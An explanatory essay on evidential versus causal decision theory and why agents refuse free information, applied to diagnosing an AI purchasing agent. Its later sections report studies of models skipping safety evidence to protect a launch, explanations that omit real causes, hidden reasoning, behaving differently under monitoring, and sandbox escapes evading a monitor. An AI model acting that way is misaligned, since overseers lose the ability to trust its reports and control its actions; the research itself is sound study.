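| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. A follower of EDT, or evidentialist, therefore takes one box. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT), or causalist, reasons that the million is either already there or not. Whatever probability she gives to the million being there, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so she takes both.

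### Paying not to see inside the box

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a variant called Optional Newcomb. Before the person chooses, the experimenters will show her what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. As before, the box is full only if the predictor expected her to end up taking one box.

Suppose an evidentialist looks in the box before choosing. If it is full, she can have $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one. If it is empty, she can have $1,000 by taking both or nothing by taking one. Her choice no longer tells her anything about the contents, because she can see them, so she takes both boxes either way. She knows this in advance, and two-boxers usually find an empty box, so looking is worth only $11,000 to her. She therefore pays $1 not to look, because she will then take one box, which is worth $990,000 − $1 = $989,999.

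She would in fact pay far more than $1. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, calls a similar case Viewcomb and calculates that with a 90% accurate predictor an evidentialist would pay up to $799,000 not to look. In general, if the predictor is right with probability q, she would pay up to (2q − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000:

| Accuracy of the predictor | Most an evidentialist would pay not to look |
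|---|---|
| 51% | $19,000 |
| 60% | $199,000 |
| 90% | $799,000 |
| 99% | $979,000 |

A causalist takes both boxes whether or not she has looked. Looking changes neither the contents nor her choice, so paying would lose her $1.

Good's theorem doesn't guarantee that looking is worthwhile for the evidentialist, because with a 99% accurate predictor, she thinks the box has a 1% chance of being full if she looks and a 99% chance if she doesn't.

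### Keeping facts from a later self

Isaacs and Levinstein do not think Optional Newcomb is the worst case for EDT. At the start, the evidentialist would most like to keep her dollar and commit herself to taking one box whatever she sees. She cannot commit herself, so she pays to prevent her later self from making a choice she now considers worse.

People with weak self-control may refuse information for a similar reason, whichever decision theory they follow. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, analysed a person deciding whether to consume something whose effect on her future welfare is unknown. She can learn about the effect for free, but her preferences are time-inconsistent, meaning she will weigh present pleasure against later harm differently when she has to choose.

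Suppose a pleasure available tomorrow is worth 1, and the harm it does afterwards is equally likely to be 1.5 or 3. Today she gives the pleasure and the harm equal weight, so she wants to abstain in either case. Tomorrow she will count the harm at half its size. If she still doesn't know how large it is, she will compare 1 with 1.125, half the average harm, and abstain. If she learns it is 3, she will count it as 1.5 and abstain. If she learns it is 1.5, she will count it as 0.75 and indulge, for a net loss of 0.5 by today's standard. Finding out therefore leaves her worse off by 0.25 on average, as she sees it today.

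This person and the evidentialist both refuse information in order to change a later choice. The table compares what they get in each state of the world:

| | If she refuses to look | If she looks |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| The harm is 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The opaque box is full | $999,999 | $1,001,000 |
| The opaque box is empty | −$1 | $1,000 |

Whichever size the harm is, refusing is at least as good as looking, because abstaining prevents the harm. A causalist with the same weakness would refuse too. In Optional Newcomb, refusing leaves the evidentialist $1,001 worse off, whatever the box contains, because she pays $1 and then leaves $1,000 behind. Taking one box is a sign that the million is there, but it doesn't cause it to be there.

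Ignorance does not always help a person with weak self-control. In the example, her present and later selves agree that she should indulge if the harm is below 1 and abstain if it is above 2. They disagree only when the harm is between 1 and 2, so information can hurt her only if it reveals a harm in that range and her later self would have abstained without it.

Tomorrow's self would like to know the size of the harm, because by her standard the information is worth 0.125 on average, so today's self has to keep it from her. In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, the person cannot commit to any later decision about consuming or learning, and each successive self may at some point choose to stop learning. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that these selves are better off in every equilibrium with such ignorance than in the one where they learn everything.

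### Making a choice depend on the facts

Ahmed and Salow propose a rule, Conditionality, that an evidentialist can follow without ever paying to avoid information. It tells an agent to make her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so freely. Looking before choosing is usually, but not always, a way to do this.

Their example is a person who can bet on heads or tails, and can program a computer to place the bet according to whether it rains tomorrow. She has four possible programs: heads in any weather, tails in any weather, heads if it rains and tails if it doesn't, or the reverse. The two programs that ignore the weather reproduce her original options, so the best of the four must be at least as good as the better of those two. This holds even if she never finds out whether it rained. The argument also needs much weaker assumptions than Good's, because it requires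 only that she can rank her options consistently, not that she maximises expected utility.

Ahmed and Salow use the rule to deal with the unmarked clock and with people who dislike risk, but it also fits Optional Newcomb. Suppose a machine could inspect the opaque box and then take one box or both on the evidentialist's behalf. She could set it to take one box whatever it found, and expect $990,000 without paying the $1 fee, so she would have no reason to refuse the machine. She does have a reason not to look for herself, because once she has seen the contents she will take both boxes. The person facing temptation would likewise welcome a machine that she could set to make her abstain whatever the harm.

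An evidentialist can therefore say that she objects to leaving the choice to a later self who will make it differently from how she would now, not to letting the facts guide it. This is a reasonable defence of paying in Optional Newcomb, but it works only when the information would affect a later decision.

### Lewis's ostrich

The philosopher David Lewis saw a more fundamental fault in EDT, which he thought recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters one cannot control. Isaacs and Levinstein quote him as also saying that it "commends the ostrich as rational", because ostriches supposedly hide their heads in the sand to avoid seeing danger.

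Gallow, in *The causal decision theorist’s guide to managing the news*, makes the charge more precise by separating two kinds of good news an act can bring. The act may be a sign that the world is already good, or a sign that the act itself is well placed to improve the world. Gallow denies that the first kind of news is a reason to act. In Optional Newcomb, paying brings only the first kind. It suggests that the box is full, while the payment and the choice it leads to can only cost her money.

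Evidentialists usually reply that in Newcomb's problem, one-boxers tend to leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, as everyone can foresee. They ask causalists, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis, in *'Why Ain'cha Rich?'*, answered that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. By the time they chose, there was no million for them to take, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

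Wells supports this answer with a case where an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box and others take both, the one-boxers will be much richer, but because the observer favoured them, not because they chose well. A person who knows the colour of her own eyes gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind, and even an evidentialist in her position would take both boxes.

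Lewis nevertheless regarded the dispute as a standoff. He tried to imagine a predictor who instead rewards whichever choice is irrational under EDT. The story is inconsistent, because once an evidentialist knows that a choice goes with a million dollars, making it is excellent news and therefore rational under EDT. So evidentialists can consistently keep believing that wealth is a sign of good choices.

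Isaacs and Levinstein think Newcomb's problem is a poor test of Lewis's charge because other theories recommend one-boxing without treating acts as news. Under functional decision theory (FDT), for example, an agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave one answer rather than another. If the predictor made his forecast by working through the same procedure, the forecast depends on that answer too, so the agent takes one box. Critics may object to this idea of dependence, but the agent is not taking one box to avoid bad news.

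### Games in which evidentialists end up poorer

Some philosophers have looked for cases in which evidentialists predictably do worse than causalists, and several of these involve free information. Frank Arntzenius imagined a person betting on baseball games between the Yankees, who win 90% of the time, and the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 or loses 2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. With no further information, she should bet on the Yankees, for an average gain of 0.7 per bet.

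Now suppose that before each bet an oracle truthfully tells her whether she will win it. If she is going to win, she would rather win 2 than 1, and if she is going to lose, she would rather lose 1 than 2. An evidentialist therefore bets on the Red Sox whatever she hears, and loses 0.7 on average. She would pay up to 1.4 per bet beforehand not to hear the oracle.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain'cha rich?”*, defend EDT against this example. They argue that the example is subtly incoherent, in a way that resembles problems with believing that an act can influence the past. They also object that the example averages over the wrong set of bets. Red Sox bettors do better than Yankees bettors both among people who hear that they will win and among people who hear that they will lose. Yankees bettors come out ahead overall because they hear good news more often. But causalists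 can say much the same about Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers do better both among people who face a full box and among people who face an empty one.

Wells designed a case in which neither side can complain of unequal opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, which gets her nothing extra. A predictor has forecast whether she will buy it, and has then set a light according to these rules:

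- If the box contains the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on.
- If it contains the bill and he expects her to buy it, he turns the light off.
- Otherwise, he tosses another coin to decide.

The agent can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 not to look. If the predictor is never wrong, these are the values of her options under EDT, not counting the fee:

| | Buys the box | Takes it for free |
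|---|---|---|
| She sees that the light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| She sees that the light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| She hasn't looked | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

If the light is on and she buys the box, it must contain the cheque, because the predictor would have turned the light off for a buyer with the bill. If she takes the box for free, there is still a one-in-three chance that it contains the bill. Buying is therefore better news, as it is when the light is off. An evidentialist who looks will waste $3,000 whatever she sees. Knowing this in advance, she pays the $2,000 fee instead of looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

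An evidentialist might say that she loses money only because she can't bind herself to look and then take the box for free. Wells replies that causalists can't bind themselves either, yet they do better, so this inability can't explain the difference.

*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) discusses another reply, from Ahmed. An evidentialist knows that she will follow EDT at the second step, and a causalist knows that she will follow CDT. They therefore have different evidence when they decide whether to look, so Ahmed concludes that comparing their earnings is unfair. Weatherson answers that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where the evidentialist expects a full box and the causalist expects an empty one. If the difference in evidence makes Wells's comparison unfair, it also undermines the argument that one-boxers are rational because they are rich.

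Weatherson also constructs a signalling game without this difference, in which evidentialists average 42 and followers of one version of CDT average 127. But the evidentialists would average more if a single payoff were lower, and that payoff plays no part in the choice on which the two theories disagree. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists cannot consistently appeal to their riches in Newcomb's problem, though he does not take the game to refute EDT.

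### Paying to spoil a signal

Isaacs and Levinstein's main case against EDT, which they call Torture, has no later decision. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will eventually free him unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he learns which, they put him in a cell and show him a green or red light in each of two rounds. Each time, the light has a 90% chance of being green if the coin landed heads, and a 90% chance of being red if it landed tails.

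Whenever John sees a red light, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will be red. His captors erase his memory after each round, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain he would make the same choice every time he saw red. He now sees a red light.

Paying can't affect the coin, which has already landed, and nothing else that John will decide depends on the colour of the lights. A causalist keeps the dollar, and so does a follower of FDT. An evidentialist compares how likely torture is given that he pays and given that he doesn't:

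1. If John doesn't pay, the red light is an ordinary reading from a device that is right 90% of the time. Heads and tails were equally likely to begin with, so his probability of torture is 0.9.
2. If he pays, he would also have paid in the first round if he had seen red then. The lights over the two rounds must therefore be red then red, or green then red.
3. If they are red then red, the first light was a genuine reading and the second was meaningless, so the probability of torture is 0.9.
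4. If they are green then red, both were genuine readings. They cancel out, so the probability is 0.5.
5. Unless John is certain that he is in the first round, he can't rule out green then red. His probability of torture given that he pays is therefore somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9.

Paying is better news, so if John cares enough about avoiding torture, he should pay under EDT. It is easier to see what has gone wrong by counting red lights. Suppose 1,000 prisoners would always pay and another 1,000 never would:

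| | Prisoners tortured | Red lights seen by those tortured | Red lights seen by those freed | Share of red lights followed by torture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would never pay | 500 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Would always pay | 500 | 945 | 145 | 86.7% |

The captors torture the same number of prisoners in both groups. Those who pay see 90 more red lights, half of them shown to prisoners who will go free, so each red light is slightly weaker evidence of torture. If John would give up $1,000,000 to turn certain torture into certain freedom, the drop in the probability of torture given a red light, from 90% to 86.7%, is worth about $33,000 to him under EDT.

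Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns a customer the day before each migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends false alarms at random. Each warning would be less worrying, but the customer would have just as many migraines. An evidentialist wouldn't buy the false alarms in advance, because buying them is no evidence about how many migraines she will have. John's choice is different because it is also evidence of what he would have done in the other round. Paying now gives him evidence that the red light in front of him may be a false alarm he has already paid for.

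The argument depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, information about where one is in the world, such as "the light is red now", cannot by itself change one's beliefs about what the world is like. John learns only that he sees red at least once, which rules out two green lights. His probability of torture is then 0.495/0.59, or about 0.84, whether he pays or not, so an evidentialist who accepts the thesis will keep the dollar.

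Most philosophers who work on such problems reject the thesis, partly because it has odd consequences. Suppose the captors replaced each green light with the sequence green, green, red, and each red light with green, red, red. John would be certain to see both colours, so the thesis implies that he could learn nothing from any single flash, even though red flashes would be twice as common in one sequence as in the other.

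Isaacs and Levinstein also show that a small change to the case makes the thesis irrelevant. The captors toss a second coin to decide whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse, so John can never have the same experience twice. When he sees a dim red light, he learns that a dim red light occurs at some point, which is a fact about the world and not just about where he is in it. His probability of torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does, as in the table, and all the major views about such reasoning agree on these figures.

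The case works equally well without memory loss if John has a twin and both are sure that they would make the same choice. This version avoids the possible objection that an agent who loses his memory isn't fully rational.

John also cannot avoid this problem by noticing his own inclinations. Some evidentialists use the "tickle defence" to argue that EDT may not recommend one-boxing. If an agent can feel the beliefs and desires that the predictor relied on, her choice gives her no further evidence about his forecast. The racing bettor could take the tip for the same reason if she felt her unease. In Torture, however, what matters is whether John actually pays in the other round, and his present choice remains evidence about that even after he notices whether he feels inclined to pay.

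In his short book *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed advises people to think about what their decisions reveal rather than what they cause. He denies that the theory (EDT) is ostrich-like. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, he replies that every standard decision theory is ostrich-like in some senses of the word, and that in other senses not even EDT is. He prefers to reserve the word for theories that would recommend changing one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because an evidentialist judges it by her present beliefs, and taking it is no sign that everything really is wonderful.

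Isaacs and Levinstein accept this point about the pill and don't insist on the word. They still think it foolish to pay for a less informative light when the information would only have changed how worried John is. Conditionality doesn't help the evidentialist here either, since John isn't protecting any later choice by making the light less informative.

### Causalists can refuse information too

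Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, showed that a causalist may sometimes refuse free information even when it affects nobody else's behaviour and she has no problem with self-control. An act is symptomatic if it is evidence for a state of the world that it does nothing to cause. When looking at the information is symptomatic, a causalist may expect that having looked will lead her to a later choice that she now thinks is bad.

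In an example adapted from Maher, a black box and a white box each contain a coin. A woman can bet that the coin in the black box is heads up, winning 50 cents if she is right and losing $1 if she is wrong. Before deciding, she may look in the white box for free. A psychologist has already predicted, with 90% accuracy, whether she will look. He placed the black box's coin heads up if he expected her to look, and tails up if he didn't. She thinks she is as likely to look as not, so she gives heads a 50% chance.

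At those odds, the bet loses 25 cents on average, so she doesn't want to make it. If she looks in the white box, knowing that she has looked will raise her probability of heads to 90%. The bet will then seem to be worth 35 cents, and she will make it. But looking doesn't change how the coin landed, so under CDT she is still choosing between no bet and a bet that loses 25 cents on average, and she should refuse to look. An evidentialist would look, because under EDT looking is worth 35 cents and refusing is worth nothing.

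The causalist's refusal depends on how likely she thinks she is to look. If she were more than about 71% sure that she would look, the chance of heads would already be high enough to make the bet attractive, and she would have no reason to refuse to look. The refusal also depends on her having no control over her later choice. If she could commit now to turning down the bet whatever happened, looking would do her no harm. Maher proves that CDT never recommends against a free observation when the agent can control her future choices.

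Skyrms's conclusion that Good's theorem holds for CDT therefore needs a further condition. Looking must not affect the coin, and the fact that she looked must also not lead her to choose differently later. Without this second condition, an observer who assumes that only evidentialists turn down free information for no causal benefit would misjudge this woman, since here the causalist refuses and the evidentialist looks.

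## How can an observer tell why an agent refused to look?

An AI agent that buys parts for a manufacturer can open a file about the seller before it closes a deal, for free and without delay, but doesn't. The access log records the refusal but not the motive, which could be any of those in the earlier sections or one of several more ordinary ones. An observer can learn more by changing only one feature of the situation and checking whether the agent still refuses.

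### Four reasons to leave the file shut

Suppose the file shows which of two loopholes in the seller's contract would hold up in court. This is Osborne's venture, with the agent as Column. Refusing to look is then strategic, because the agent gets 2 if the seller signs, thinking the file is shut, and 0.3 if the seller sees it opened and walks away.

In an insurance version, the file is an audit that shows whether the seller will default, and opening it also reveals the result to insurers. The manufacturer has $100,000 and a 25% chance of losing $64,000 to a default. Its utility is the square root of its wealth. Fairly priced insurance costs $16,000 and leaves it with $84,000 for certain. If the manufacturer opens the audit before buying insurance, insurers will charge either nothing or the full $64,000, so it faces a gamble that it values the same as a certain $81,000.

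A version with a rebate has the same structure as Optional Newcomb. The seller has already decided whether to include a $10,000 rebate, using a forecast that is right 99% of the time, and included it only if it expected the agent to end up waiving a $100 credit. The file shows whether the rebate is there. An EDT agent would claim the credit after reading the file, whatever it found, so opening the file has an expected value of 0.01 × $10,000 + $100 = $200. Leaving the file shut and waiving the credit has an expected value of $9,900.

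In the last version, opening the file is simply bad news, as in Torture. Something in a seller's emails makes the agent more likely to open the file, though the agent can't detect what it is. In the company's records, 40% of sellers were bad when the agent opened the file and 25% when it didn't. A good seller earns the company $100 and a bad one loses it $20, but an agent that reads the file can cancel a bad order. Under EDT, opening the file is worth 0.6 × $100 = $60, and leaving it shut is worth 0.75 × $100 − 0.25 × $20 = $70.

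### Changing one feature at a time

An observer can test the agent's motive by letting it open the file in secret, while everyone else still believes the file is shut. In the venture, the agent now gets 3 by opening the file and 2 by refusing, so it opens the file. The insurance motive for refusing also disappears, because an agent that alone knows the audit result buys cover at the old price only if a default is coming. This private knowledge is worth about $95,900. Secrecy doesn't change the rebate, which the seller has already settled, or the link between opening files and bad sellers, so an evidential reasoner still refuses in both cases.

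The observer can next have the seller seal its decision before the agent can open the file. In the venture, opening then gets the agent 3 instead of 2 if the seller has signed and 0.3 instead of 0.2 if it hasn't, so a strategic agent has no reason to refuse. But if the seller based its sealed decision on a 99% accurate forecast of whether the agent would open the file, EDT values opening at 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.33, and refusing at about 1.98. An evidential reasoner therefore refuses, while a causal one still opens the file. The two differ whenever the forecast is more than about 62% accurate.

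Fixing what the agent does later divides the cases differently. In the venture, software that both sides can inspect could bar the agent from using either loophole. The seller then signs, and the agent gets 2 whether or not it has read the file. In the rebate version, the software could waive the credit whatever the file shows, so reading it would no longer be a sign that the rebate is missing. This removes both motives for refusing, but it also makes the information useless to the agent. The agent is then indifferent to reading the file, so the observer should offer a small reward for opening it.

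That reward wouldn't tempt an agent that refuses because opening is bad news. If the agent can't cancel the order, opening is worth 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $20 = $52 under EDT, and refusing is still worth $70. The gap grows from $10 to $18 because the agent can no longer use the file to decide whether to cancel. Fixing the later act doesn't remove the reason to refuse in the insurance case either. If the manufacturer must buy cover at whatever price insurers ask, publishing the audit still exposes it to the gamble worth $81,000.

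If the manufacturer buys cover before the audit results come out, it keeps $84,000 whatever they show, so the insurance motive ends. The seller in the venture would still walk away, and the rebate would still depend on the forecast. Cover could end the bad-news refusal only if it paid the difference between a good seller and a bad one, so that the agent no longer cared which it had.

| Why the agent refuses | It can look secretly | The seller's move is sealed first | Its later act is visibly fixed | It is insured first |
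|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller would react | Opens | Opens, unless it reasons evidentially about a reliable forecast | Opens | Refuses |
| Insurers would change their prices | Opens | Refuses | Refuses | Opens |
| It is guarding a later choice, as in Optional Newcomb | Refuses | Refuses | Opens | Refuses |
| Opening is bad news, as in Torture | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses, unless the cover pays out on the same news |

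"Opens" assumes that the small reward is available wherever reading the file would otherwise change nothing. In the insurance row, sealing the seller's move fails because insurers can still change their prices. A binding quote from an insurer would work.

These tests follow from the models and are not an established instrument. An agent may have two motives at once, and a language model may answer the same prompt differently from run to run, so an observer would have to compare refusal rates over many runs.

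The third row alone isn't enough to identify EDT. A person with weak self-control may also refuse in secret and stop refusing once her later act is fixed, and the same is true of Maher's causalist, who expects that looking would lead her into a bad bet. The observer can also check whether refusing leaves the agent worse off in every state. It does in the rebate version, where an agent who refuses to look and waives the credit ends up $100 poorer whether or not the rebate is there, but it doesn't in the other two cases.

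### Three harder cases

The seller might read the agent's code before deciding whether to sign. A developer who knows this has a causal reason to build an agent that leaves such files shut, because the seller will sign with that agent (a payoff of 2) and turn away one that would open them (0.3). But by the time the agent chooses, the seller has already decided. A purely causal reasoner would open the file at that point, so a seller who had read its code won't have signed. The refusal can therefore be strategic on the developer's part even if the agent isn't reasoning about effects.

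*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) would treat what the seller finds in the code as depending on what the agent's decision procedure recommends. The paper distinguishes this dependence from mere correlation, such as that between opening files and bad sellers, which an agent following FDT would disregard. It also claims that such agents give information a non-negative value and don't need binding commitments. In the venture, that holds if the seller reads all of the code. The seller can then see that the agent will deal honestly even after opening the file, so the agent gets the same 2 as by refusing. If the seller checks only whether the agent opens files, the FDT agent has to leave this one shut.

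The seller can also run the agent's code instead of reading it. If the seller tests the agent in a simulated purchase that the agent can't tell from a real one, even a causal reasoner may refuse to open the file, because opening it in the simulation would cause the seller to walk away.

An observer can separate the effects of being informed from what choosing to look reveals by having a scheduler open the file on deals picked at random. Sellers who see the file being opened still walk away, and insurers still change their prices. In the rebate version, an evidentialist still expects to claim the credit once it has seen the file, so it would pay up to $9,700 to switch the scheduler off, provided the forecast takes the scheduler into account. But a random opening reveals nothing about the seller's emails. If the agent opens half of all files when left to itself, 32.5% of sellers are bad overall,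 so the scheduler will find bad sellers in 32.5% of the files it opens, instead of the 40% found in files the agent chooses to open. An agent that refused only because choosing to open was bad news therefore has no objection to the scheduler.

The tests also fail if the agent doesn't believe that its look will stay secret. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the seller will find out, opening the file in the venture is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 1.92, so it still refuses for a strategic reason. The observer, who knows that the look is secret, may then mistake it for an evidential reasoner. To avoid this, the observer can ask the agent separately how likely the seller is to find out, or let it go through several deals in which its look stays secret.

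Language models in particular may suspect that the whole purchase is a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of awareness of being evaluated and of reasoning about being graded, which the model did not always put into words.

### Duller reasons

An observer should rule out simpler explanations before using decision theory to explain the refusal. Opening the file may not be free, because it uses processing time or room in the model's working memory. The company may have told the agent to consult only approved documents. The file may contain personal data that privacy rules forbid the agent to read. Reading it might create a duty to report a problem. Training may also have given the agent a habit of finishing tasks quickly, or of avoiding files with certain kinds of names.

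The same method works here. The observer can pay for the processing time, withdraw the instruction, replace the personal data with company accounts, or give the duty to someone else, and see whether the agent still refuses. If the agent refuses out of habit, changing the payoffs should not affect its refusal, but renaming the file should.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) did part of this in an experiment where four language models decided whether to launch a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. A model could first inspect evidence about the system's safety or launch at once. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and halting earned nothing. Tafveez varied the chance of a problem, its seriousness, the cost of inspection and how the prompt presented the evidence. Each model went through all 900 resulting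 scenarios five times.

When the prompt offered a named report directly, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and o3 48%. The severity of the possible problem affected these rates most. For o3, the rate rose from 15% for negligible problems to 89% for serious ones. The probability of a problem affected them much less than it should have. If every hidden problem would cause a failure, and a model would halt on finding one, inspecting is worth 150 points times the probability of a problem, before subtracting any penalty for inspecting. Its value therefore rises from 15 points at a 10% probability to 105 at 70%, but that increase in probability raised the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points.

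In a follow-up on 50 of the scenarios, Tafveez separated cost from duty. These are the shares of runs in which each model inspected the evidence:

| | Free, no duty | Costs 60 points, no duty | Free, but brings a duty to fix problems and possible delay or cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| o3 | 100% | 18% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32% | 90% |

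When Tafveez removed the threat of cancellation but kept the duty, o3's inspection rate went back up to 86% and Sonnet 4.6's to 96%. Most of the drop therefore came from the threat to the launch, and at most a small part from wanting to avoid responsibility. When models lost 60 points for inspecting, mentioning a duty made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 inspect more often. Tafveez suggests the mention may have made inspection look like part of the procedure. The 50 scenarios included cases picked because models had often skipped inspection in them, so the percentages don't show how common skipping is in general.

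The most useful figure for the purchasing agent is the 100% in the first column, which means that all four models looked every time when looking was free and carried no duty. But in these scenarios nobody was watching to respond to the look, and no predictor had acted on a forecast, so the models had neither a strategic nor an evidential reason to refuse.

### Language models in bargaining and Newcomb-like problems

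Recent bargaining experiments include another player, but the experimenters decide who knows what. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) measures how language-model agents respond to truthful information when their roles and the rules stay the same, and its bargaining experiments vary which side receives it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) has models bargain over a supply contract when the buyer privately knows whether demand is high or low. The main experiment tests all 16 combinations of two buyer types, two choices of who proposes first, and four settings for how patient the parties are. The models get all the figures they need but no explanation of the strategy. The benchmark is an equilibrium from earlier theory in which buyers sometimes reveal their type and sometimes hide it.

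Experiments on Newcomb-like problems give some evidence about whether a model is capable of evidential refusal. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The prompt rated the other player's similarity to the model from 0% to 100%. A causal reasoner should ignore this score, while an evidential reasoner may cooperate with a similar player, because cooperating is a sign that the other will too.

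With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the similarity score rose, six models went from never cooperating to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, and was zero when the score was 100%. Each setting had ten runs, so the rates are rough, but the differences between models are too large to attribute to chance.

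Kundu and colleagues also had another model look for 17 kinds of justification in the players' written reasoning. Maximising one's own payoff was important throughout. Arguments that similar reasoners will choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. Two models could therefore refuse the same file for different reasons. But some of the cooperation looks more like a response to the wording. Three models cooperated even when the prompt only mentioned that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that were random noise.

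Other tests use direct questions about such problems. DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like situations, has 407 questions with correct answers and another 130 about which choice a model favours. Random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues' *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5 got 98% right. A model that scores this well can work out what an evidentialist or a causalist would do with the seller's file, but the score doesn't show which of them the model will imitate when it makes a purchase. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, in its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tended to have attitudes more favourable to EDT.

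None of these bargaining or Newcomb-like experiments let a model choose to stay uninformed before it played. Tafveez's models had that choice but faced no opponent or predictor. An experiment that offers the choice and includes an opponent or predictor would be easy to build from the table above. Until someone runs one, there is no direct evidence that any language model refuses information for strategic or evidential reasons.

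### Why not just ask the agent?

The purchasing agent can explain its decision and may well write out its reasoning before it acts. Tafveez's results show that such explanations can differ greatly from what causes a decision. Almost all the models' explanations, both for inspecting and for skipping, compared expected values, and none of those for skipping were classified as strategic ignorance. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the classification put any explanation containing such a comparison under expected value, and every prompt supplied the numbers to compare.

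Tafveez then changed one detail at a time in selected cases where a model had skipped the evidence. Presenting the same evidence as a report to be found, instead of as scattered background records, reversed between 48% and 80% of the decisions, depending on the model. The new explanations mentioned this change only 20% to 68% of the time. By contrast, when Tafveez raised the chance of a problem, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in more than 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Tafveez picked cases where a change could matter, so these figures show that explanations can miss a cause but don't measure how often they do.

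A model may also do the relevant reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Comparing 2 with 0.3 and deciding to leave a file shut takes far less thought than that, so a lack of written reasoning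 doesn't show that the agent never considered the seller's reaction.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models omit content in ordinary use, without being told to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that the leading models had little control over their written reasoning, and considered this good for safety. In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. They expect written reasoning to become a weaker guide as models improve.

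In interviews for its system card, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly asked the interviewers to check its statements about itself against evidence of its internal states. An agent's stated reasons for refusing to look are still useful as hypotheses. For example, an agent may write that it left a file closed because the seller would walk away if it looked. If that is the real reason, the agent should open the file once it believes it can do so secretly, and the observer can check whether it does.

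That check also has a weakness, because AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored. An agent may refuse a "secret" look because it suspects the observer, even if it isn't worried about the seller. The log may also be wrong about whether the agent looked. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, with a monitor that saw only the model's actions, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. 凤凰网科技 adds that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

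An observer who doubts the file-access log can plant a harmless detail in the file, such as a discount the seller gives to anyone who asks for it by name, and see whether the agent asks for it.
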